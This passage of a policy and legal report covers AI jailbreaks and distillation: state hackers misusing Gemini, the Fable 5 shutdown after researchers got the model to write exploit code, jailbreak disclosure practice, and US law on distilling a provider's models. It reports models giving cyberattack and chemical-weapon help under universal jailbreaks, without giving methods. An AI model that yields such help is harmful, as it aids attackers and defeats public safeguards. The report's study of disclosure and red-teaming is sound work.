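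Even the better result is limited, because a model that resists one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to another. Days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### State-linked users

Most of the public evidence about state-linked users comes from Google, which reported in January 2025 that more than 40 state-backed hacking groups had used Gemini. The groups came from Iran, China, North Korea, Russia and at least 16 other countries, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. Groups from China and Iran used it most, according to Computer Weekly's *How government hackers are trying to exploit Google Gemini AI*. Microsoft and OpenAI published similar findings in 2024 about Iranian, Chinese, North Korean and Russian groups.

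Few of the groups seemed interested in Gemini's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* reports that Google saw only a "handful" of attempts to get past them. All used publicly available jailbreaks and failed.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that North Korean, Iranian and Chinese groups were still misusing Gemini, and it gave more detail the following February. One Chinese group, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to support its hacking. Gemini refused when the group tried to create tools that Google's policies forbid. Another Chinese group, APT31, invented a cover story and asked for help analysing possible attacks on specific American targets. Google acknowledges that such requests blur the line between a routine security assessment and malicious reconnaissance.

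Anthropic's disclosures include the Chinese state-sponsored hacking operation of late 2025. Z.AI also learned from a safeguard when it stopped trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, but Anthropic does not present that commercial case as the work of a state.

In most of these cases, the users wanted help with something else and ran into a refusal. A government might also map a model's refusals systematically, to learn what its own hackers or an enemy's could use the model for. But a provider would have trouble recognising this. Google disrupted the campaigns in its February report partly because the groups had made security mistakes, so it may have missed more careful groups, such as an intelligence service working through a front company.

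By November 2026, attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous AI agents, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. If agents can also search for jailbreaks, hours of human effort will become a poor measure of how well a safeguard protects a model.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 a report about one bypass led the US government to restrict Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block more of the dangerous security requests, even though this meant blocking many harmless ones too.

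Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

Amazon called administration officials about the findings on Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat.

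The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, its most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That basis leaves open whether API access is an export. The department had often used private letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never used them so broadly.

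Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

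On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in their negotiations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier or these promises did more to end the restrictions. If CAISI considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, the promises may have mattered a great deal.

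### How serious the weakness was

Anthropic maintained from the start that the weakness was narrow and minor. In its 12 June statement, it said the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that recalling models over such weaknesses would essentially stop every frontier provider from releasing new models.

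Anthropic's later tests supported the comparison. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

The government's case is known mainly through unnamed officials and other sources. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

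Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have extracted from a much more capable model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but has not published enough for outsiders to check. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

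In its first statement, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had found vulnerabilities but not that the model had written exploit code, which the company disclosed on 30 June. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development among the high-risk uses. By the company's own standards, Amazon had found a real failure, even if the result was harmless.

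Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. Her experience makes her view valuable outside evidence, although Anthropic gave her the report.

Other commentators suspected political motives, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. On the published evidence, the weakness was real but too small to justify withdrawing the model from everyone.

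The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. In July Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack
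- how easily an attacker can find the technique

If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its overall rating is 0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding would probably get that rating if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect it. The rule is a sensible way to measure the extra harm a jailbreak makes possible. But a government may also care that a safeguard failed at all, since the next failure could expose something that other models can't do.

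### Whether to publish a flaw

Publishing a jailbreak pressures the provider to fix it and warns other companies whose models may have the same weakness. It also gives attackers the method, perhaps before anyone has fixed it. Anthropic's scale gives the maximum discoverability score to a technique already public, and can give zero to one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. Publication can therefore make a jailbreak more serious.

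Under a long-standing compromise in software security, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a limited time for a repair, and then publishes. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated this process when a flaw affects several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house for jailbreaks, with a common standard for rating them.

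Researchers found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies required people reporting jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to sign confidentiality agreements, which remained in force even after the jailbreak was fixed. These agreements may prevent them from warning another company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

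Google argues that such programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper informally reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, by e-mail, with evidence that the model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

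Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is closer to software security practice. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But it pays nothing and covers only one type of harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have broadly welcomed programmes that reward people for reporting bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Researchers who test without permission still take a legal risk, because reporting a jailbreak may mean admitting that they broke the terms of service.

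The compromise of waiting a few months before publishing a jailbreak works best for closed models, since the provider can update its safeguards for every customer at once. A developer can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the delay wouldn't make publication safe.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by publishing results without methods. The British institute also withheld the names of the two systems it compared, so customers can't tell which one an expert broke in ten minutes. FAR.AI named the models it tested, which helps customers choose a safer one but also lets attackers see which ones are easiest to break.

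## Terms of service: what providers forbid and whether it binds

Providers' terms of service forbid jailbreaking and training on their models' answers, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak, or a company that openly says whose answers it trained on, may be admitting to a breach of contract. Courts have barely considered whether these bans are enforceable. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no developer had yet sued over its terms for damages or an injunction. Sokhansanj mentions a more recent lawsuit over jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

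### What the contracts forbid

The table compares the terms of three American APIs with those of Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. It draws on OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training competing models | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden unless Anthropic approves | Forbidden | Forbidden without authorisation |
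| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, including "model extraction" | Forbidden, as is duplicating the service | Forbidden, including extracting weights | Forbidden |
| Automated collection | Only in ways the service permits | No separate rule | Restricted for answers based on Google Search | No scripts that imitate manual use |
| Testing safeguards | No bypassing of safety measures | Left to a separate usage policy | No bypassing of safety features | No jailbreaks, and no testing for system weaknesses without permission |
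| Excluded countries and owners | Supported countries only, and nobody on US restricted-party lists | Supported regions only, and no firms controlled from unsupported ones | Available regions only | No restriction |

Moonshot's ban on scripts makes sense for a consumer product, but an API provider can hardly forbid automation, since APIs are meant for software to use. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT but not the API, also forbid users to extract output automatically. *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft* (2025), by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, cited this consumer rule in discussing OpenAI's complaint against DeepSeek. If DeepSeek queried the API, OpenAI would probably have to rely on its ban on competing models instead.

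Providers word their bans on building competitors differently. OpenAI forbids customers to use output to develop competing models, while Anthropic forbids them to access the service in order to build a competing product. A company that collected answers for its help desk and later decided to train a rival chatbot on them would clearly break OpenAI's rule, but it could tell Anthropic that it had never accessed Claude for that purpose. None of the four contracts defines exactly what counts as competing. OpenAI does let customers train models that classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models.

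Moonshot AI, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, tells users of its programming tool not to train other models on its outputs (*Community Guidelines*). Databricks, an American company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, imposes a similar ban on its customers. By contrast, DeepSeek (2025) expressly allows API customers to use its outputs for "training other models (such as model distillation)". An American company that distils DeepSeek's models this way therefore has permission, whereas Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distilling Claude without permission.

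Anthropic is the only one of the four that also restricts customers by ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred firms that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve. The rule applies wherever the firm operates, so a Beijing company can't get access by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. An executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

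The ban covers firms controlled by excluded countries, and the 50% threshold is only one example of such control. A company with a 40% Chinese shareholder therefore can't be certain that it may use Claude. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity, but a shell company may conceal its real owners.

### Whether a provider could win damages

If a provider sued a competitor for training a model on its outputs, it would have to show that the competitor accepted the contract, that the contract's ban on such training is valid, that the competitor broke it, and that the provider lost money as a result. The provider would also need a court or arbitrator with jurisdiction over the competitor, and the competitor could dispute all of these points.

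Acceptance of the terms is easiest to prove against a direct customer. OpenAI's customers accept its agreement by clicking "I agree" or by using the service, and American courts routinely enforce contracts that people accept with a click. A person who clicks under a false name is still bound, but the provider then has to prove which company that person was working for.

Intermediaries are a bigger problem. A company that buys access from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms, and SenseTime allegedly bought recordings of other people's conversations with Claude. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of service bind only those who deal with the provider, not others who later obtain the output. If a customer posts answers online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to the terms.

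The provider could still sue the reseller. It might also sue the competitor for knowingly inducing the reseller to break its contract, which is a separate wrong in American law. A competitor that bans its own users from distilling its models would have trouble claiming it didn't know about the provider's ban.

Henderson and Lemley's main objection to the validity of these terms is that providers are trying to control something they don't own. Copyright largely doesn't protect model outputs, and it may not protect the weights either. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the output to the customer. Henderson and Lemley compare the restrictions to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they look up.

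US copyright law preempts, or overrides, some state-law claims that would give a company similar control over copying. Courts disagree about when it preempts contract claims, which arise under state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings that copyright didn't protect. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's contract claim accusing Google of copying its transcriptions. The website didn't own the copyright in the songs, much as an AI provider doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers.

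A provider could reply that a contract restricts only the customer who accepted it, whereas copyright restricts everyone. It could add that it sells access to a service and can set conditions on that access without owning the answers. Winston & Strawn consider contract law a better basis for many companies' claims than the alternatives. They may well be right, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement between the courts.

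The objection also depends on where the customer is. Anthropic and OpenAI apply California law to most customers but Irish law to those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, where American preemption doesn't apply. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the database directive did not stop Ryanair from contractually restricting the use of flight data that the directive left unprotected.

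A court might also refuse to enforce a ban on training competing models because it violates antitrust law or public policy. Henderson and Lemley therefore think such bans are even less likely to survive than bans on harmful uses. A defendant could also point out that developers ignore them. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. This is awkward for OpenAI, but its terms and Anthropic's both state that failing to enforce a rule once doesn't waive it.

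Some lawmakers already rely on such terms. California's AI Transparency Act says developers' licences must require licensees to keep a feature that labels AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to assume that courts will enforce such licences.

A provider trying to prove a breach can see a customer's queries but not how the customer trains a model. Anthropic's terms forbid even an attempt to access Claude to build a competing product, so Anthropic would have to prove the customer's purpose, but not that a finished model contains anything from Claude. OpenAI requires customers to keep their account details accurate, and a breach of that rule is even easier to prove.

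A competitor that distills a model through the API has paid for its queries, so the provider's main loss is the business that the new model takes away. To calculate that loss, a court would have to separate the effect of distillation from that of the competitor's own work, which outside analysts have been unable to do.

The contract may also limit what the provider can recover. Suppose a competitor pays $500,000 for a year of queries and builds a model that costs the provider $20 million in profits. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, so Anthropic could recover at most $500,000. OpenAI could recover more, because customers who break its usage restrictions can owe lost profits and its 12-month cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

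Anthropic's cap on damages might not protect a customer who lied, such as a competitor that used false accounts. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but can limit them for a simple breach of contract. The cap would probably protect a competitor that used its own name.

Anthropic sends most disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin, and OpenAI also requires arbitration. This could help a provider enforce its terms against a Chinese company, because China has agreed by treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with exceptions such as public policy, but enforces American court judgments much less reliably. However, arbitration is usually private, so a provider that won might not create a precedent.

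Both companies can still ask a court for an injunction. An injunction might be worth more than capped damages if it stopped a competitor in the United States from selling its model, but it would achieve little against a developer in China that had already published the weights. An American provider's claim is therefore strongest against a direct customer with assets in the United States or Europe, and weakest against the campaigns that providers complain about most.

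### What a provider can do on its own

A provider can stop serving a customer without winning a lawsuit. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking its restrictions, and can end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. OpenAI can suspend a customer without warning when it considers this necessary. Moonshot AI reserves the right to decide for itself whether a user has breached its terms, close accounts without notice and cancel services the user has already paid for.

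Closing an account avoids most of the problems with a lawsuit. A business can usually choose its customers, so the provider doesn't have to calculate its loss, and it matters little whether copyright law would defeat a claim for damages. But closing an account can't recover answers the customer has already saved, and it works poorly against someone with many identities. According to Anthropic, one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as the company banned them.

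An honest customer suspended by mistake can suffer more than a professional reseller suspended for a real violation. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, though it promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the problem is resolved. OpenAI lets individual users appeal.

### The five cases

A competitor that queries the API in its own name is the easiest defendant to sue. It accepted the contract, it can't easily deny who it is, and the ban covers training a rival coding model. Its best defence is that the ban is invalid. DeepSeek would permit the same use of its API.

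The competitor with false accounts breaks more rules, and may have given false account details, bought someone else's access and evaded a regional restriction. Henderson and Lemley's objection is weaker against these rules because the rules govern access to the service rather than what customers do with text afterwards. The deception might also amount to fraud or a computer crime. But this competitor is harder to identify and probably harder to reach with legal action.

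The public evaluation institute does not breach the terms by asking mathematics questions. Its cybersecurity tests could conflict with a usage policy or a ban on bypassing safeguards unless the provider has agreed to them. Publishing the results can also conflict with a provider's terms. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose outputs from some preview products to third parties, although Google exempts a list of models. The institute could probably still publish scores, but perhaps not the model's answers.

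A government agency that signs up in its own name is generally bound like any other customer, except where the law gives it special treatment. OpenAI's agreement states this rule and defines government entities to include foreign ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for US federal agencies contain the same core restrictions as their standard terms. But US procurement law overrides some standard clauses, such as open-ended promises to cover a supplier's losses, and has its own procedure for contract disputes.

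American courts generally can't hear claims against foreign states, but commercial activity is an exception. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that whether an act is commercial depends on its nature, not its purpose. Any business can buy API access, so a court would probably treat a foreign agency's purchase as commercial even if its purpose was spying. Collecting on a judgment would be harder, because the law protects much state property from seizure.

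The intelligence service in the fourth case avoids signing anything. Its consulting firm accepts the terms and is bound by them. Under ordinary agency law, the service would be bound too if it had authorised the firm to sign on its behalf, even if the provider didn't know the service was involved. But governments often allow only designated officials to commit them, and the US government isn't bound merely because a contractor claimed to have authority. The provider may therefore have a claim only against the firm, which may have few assets. If the firm lied about its client, the provider could probably cancel the contract.

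It is less clear which rule the firm would have broken. Measuring how well a model can hack is not the same as building a competing product or reverse engineering the service. The provider's best argument might be that the firm gave access to a client in an excluded country, or that its questions violated the usage policy. If the client was a friendly government and the questions were permitted, the firm might not have breached the terms.

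An independent researcher who tests safeguards by sending prohibited requests probably breaks a usage policy. The researcher has less clearly bypassed a safeguard, since asking plain questions and counting the refusals doesn't circumvent one. The provider would suffer almost no loss, so a court is unlikely to award substantial damages. The researcher is more likely to lose the account halfway through the study, and could face large legal costs even if the provider sued and lost.

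### Safe harbours for researchers

Researchers have asked providers to remove these risks with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) proposed a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary because researchers whose accounts are suspended can no longer query the model, even if the provider has promised not to sue.

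Deciding who qualifies for a safe harbour is difficult because a criminal can also claim to be doing research. Providers could approve researchers in advance, but then they could turn away their critics. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside organisations such as universities vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal. Even a generous safe harbour would not bind prosecutors, who can decide for themselves whether the testing was a crime.

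In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group, including software security experts, set out a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. Broad scope matters because a programme limited to ordinary software bugs leaves out jailbreaks and many other model failures.

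Providers have adopted only parts of this. None of the four contracts in the table contains a general exception for good-faith safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to what researchers want by offering ways to report jailbreaks, but these don't necessarily protect a researcher who had to break the rules to find one.

Some testers negotiate their own contracts instead. Hurel and colleagues recommend time-limited access and a clear division of security duties between developer and evaluator. Such contracts suit established evaluation firms, which need deeper access than an ordinary account provides, but they don't help a researcher whom the provider has refused.

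Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit them by statute, partly because private terms discourage honest research. They accept that this would leave providers with fewer ways to stop misuse. A statute could also protect researchers even without the provider's permission, which no voluntary safe harbour can guarantee.

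## Domestic law: computer crime, trade secrets and copyright

A provider that relies on its terms of service can sue only the people who accepted them. Officials and companies that call distillation theft or hacking are alleging more than a breach of contract. Laws on computer crime, fraud and trade secrets also bind people who never accepted any terms, and some carry prison sentences. Congress wrote the main American statutes before anyone sold access to a language model. Under each statute, a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove a different set of facts, called elements, so the same campaign can violate one statute but not another.

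### Access without authorisation

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. In *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (2025), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed four elements of the Act's broadest offence: a person must intentionally access a computer, lack authorisation, and thereby obtain information, and the computer must be "protected". Practically every computer on the internet is protected, and a model's answer is information, so a case about an API would mostly be about authorisation. Someone with some authorisation can also break the law by exceeding it.

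The Supreme Court narrowed this second form of the offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. According to the Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, the majority found nothing in the statute that made liability depend on a person's purpose. The majority asked only whether the gates were up or down, meaning whether the person could enter the system, or the relevant part of it, at all.

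A customer who pays for an API and trains a rival model on its outputs is using authorized access for a forbidden purpose, much like the police sergeant in *Van Buren v. United States*. Sokhansanj therefore concludes that an ordinary breach of a provider's terms doesn't generally violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The court also worried that the government's reading would produce arbitrary results. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* explains that criminal liability would have depended on whether an employer phrased its rule as a limit on use or on access. OpenAI's ban on building competitors restricts use, while Anthropic's restricts access, so under that reading the same conduct could have been a crime against Anthropic but only a breach of contract with OpenAI.

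Websites that anyone can read get even less protection. hiQ Labs collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in hiQ's favour. It reasoned that access "without authorization" doesn't apply where a site is generally open and its owner merely turns away a particular person or bot. This reasoning would help a developer that collects chatbot conversations people have posted online, but would be much less help to one that queries an API, which answers only requests that carry a valid key.

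### Returning after a ban

A provider can withdraw permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook, with users' consent, after Facebook had blocked its IP address and sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking the terms of use would not by itself have been access without authorisation, but that continuing after the letter was.

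In the Eddings case, a woman who had left her job at a charity used a still-working link to a board member's e-mail account to download internal documents. Her friend Frances Eddings then threatened to release them unless the charity paid. The Third Circuit overturned Eddings's hacking conviction because the charity had done nothing to withdraw the woman's access until after the downloads, and no contract had made that access depend on her job. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit had upheld the convictions of former employees who borrowed a colleague's login after their company had cancelled their own.

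A distiller that opens new accounts after losing its old ones looks more like the employees with the borrowed login. But the provider would have to prove that it had banned the distiller and that the distiller knew. Closing an account in an invented customer's name doesn't clearly prove either if the provider doesn't know who is behind the account. A letter to the distiller, or blocks that its staff had to work around, would make a much stronger case.

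Chinese companies are in a different position, because Anthropic's published policy excludes them from the start. It is unclear whether such a policy counts as a gate, since the Supreme Court left open in *Van Buren* whether only technical barriers count or also limits in contracts and policies.

*United States v. Cuomo* (2025) is the most useful decision on false identities. Cuomo's company sold information about where debtors worked. Its staff opened accounts on New York State's website in the debtors' names, began applications for unemployment insurance, and entered the debtors' social security numbers and addresses to reach their employment records. Cuomo argued that the website was open to everyone. The Second Circuit upheld his convictions because opening an account did not entitle him to pass the later check of social security number and address, which was meant to keep people out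 of one another's records. The software enforced that check, so the court did not need to decide whether a contractual rule would have been enough.

New York's system had two levels of access. The first required only a name and a working e-mail address, and the second required proof of identity. An API that accepts any e-mail address and payment card is more like the first level, and a false name there proves little about authorisation. If a provider asks for identity documents and the customer sends someone else's, the case looks much more like Cuomo's. Checking identities therefore improves a provider's legal position even when some impostors get through.

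Commentators mostly agree that false accounts are the weak point in a distiller's defence. CNAS writes that using fraudulent credentials may violate the CFAA. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, considers violations likely in campaigns with thousands of accounts designed to defeat access controls. However, no court has applied the CFAA to such a campaign.

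Intermediaries complicate matters because the person who sends a request may not be the person who wanted the answer. The Ninth Circuit considered a related problem in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes the Comet browser, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that a district judge granted a preliminary injunction in March but found it a close question. The appeals court disagreed because the facts did not show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not decide whether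 the access was authorised.

A company that distils through a reseller might argue that only the reseller accessed the provider's computers. This argument is stronger for a company that only buys recordings of other people's conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did, than for one that writes the prompts. A company that writes the prompts is in much the same position as the shoppers, since they, rather than Perplexity, told the assistant what to do.

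A provider that sues under the CFAA usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating the campaign can count towards this. Profits lost to a rival model probably can't, because the statute counts lost revenue only when it results from an interruption of service.

Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement, including under the CFAA, against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Someone who uses false accounts to collect a model's answers fits that description only loosely.

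### Fraud and stolen keys

Wire fraud may be easier to prove than hacking because it doesn't depend on which restrictions count as barriers to access. A prosecutor must show that someone intentionally used a material lie and interstate communications in a scheme to obtain money or property. A lie is material if it could influence the victim's decision, and a Chinese developer that poses as an American start-up is lying about a fact that determines whether Anthropic will serve it. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years.

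*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) weakened a defence the distiller could raise, that it paid the full price and cheated nobody. A painting contractor had won public contracts by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, and then did the painting. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions and held that prosecutors need not prove an intention to cause economic loss.

Unlike the contractor, however, a distiller obtains answers rather than money. The Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property under the fraud statutes, but not an unissued government licence. Computing time sold by the token seems closer to property than such a licence does, but this argument is still untested.

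An older software dispute involved conduct much like distillation. World Programming, a British company, bought inexpensive copies of a statistics program from the American company SAS Institute, studied how it behaved, and wrote a competing program with the same functions without ever seeing SAS's source code. A federal judge in North Carolina ruled that World Programming had broken the licence, and a jury then found that it had fraudulently obtained the software by concealing its purpose. The court tripled the damages to about $79 million under a state law on unfair trade practices, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2017. An AI provider could make the same fraud argument against a competitor that hid its purpose when buying access, even if the competitor used its real name.

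The legal case is simpler when the keys are stolen. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of "oai reverse proxy" under the CFAA and other laws for reselling customers' stolen credentials for the OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The service's users clearly lacked Microsoft's permission, since every key belonged to a customer who had not agreed to share it. According to CNAS, people used the service to make sexual deepfakes, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain. The CFAA also has a separate ban on trafficking in passwords, which Lawfare discusses in its analysis of *Van Buren*.

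Not all resellers of access to American models use stolen keys. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, taking payment in yuan and forwarding each request through accounts registered abroad. The article calls the trade illegal. The illegality is clearest where a reseller steals keys or uses false identity documents. A reseller that opened an account in its own name and then shared it against the rules might only have breached its contract.

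### Trade secrets

American federal law protects information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because other people don't know it and couldn't easily find it out by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, for example that someone acquired the secret by improper means such as misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy or electronic espionage. Reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, is a proper means.

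Improper means may be easy to prove when a campaign uses false accounts, because the accounts are misrepresentations. Secrecy is much harder to prove. As Sokhansanj argues, a model's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account, so the provider isn't keeping them secret. Maldonado agrees that outputs aren't trade secrets, and adds that a provider would struggle to prove the link between the outputs and the new model's abilities.

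*Compulife Software v. Newman* is the best precedent for treating model extraction through a public API as trade secret misappropriation. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums and let the public request individual quotes from it. A competitor used a bot to request more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit held that a database can be a trade secret even if every quote in it is public, and that taking enough of the quotes can amount to taking the database. In 2024, on a second appeal, it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the secret.

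*Compulife* is of limited use to an AI provider whose only complaint is that a competitor learned from ordinary answers. The provider could argue by analogy that 16 million answers together are not public, even though each one is. But each quote was a piece of Compulife's secret, so someone who collected all of them would have the whole database. A model's answers aren't pieces of its weights, and a distiller that collected a billion of them would still have to train its own model. Sokhansanj also notes that *Compulife* involved allegations of copied software code.

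Hidden reasoning traces are much better candidates for trade secret protection. Providers encrypt or withhold them, which is a reasonable measure to keep them secret, and they are valuable partly because competitors lack them. Sokhansanj accepts that the legal analysis would change if distillers could get full traces. If Anthropic is right that four Chinese companies collected reasoning traces from Claude, the companies may have taken something that trade secret law protects. They could still argue that the model output the traces in response to text any customer could have sent, or that they got only a reconstruction.

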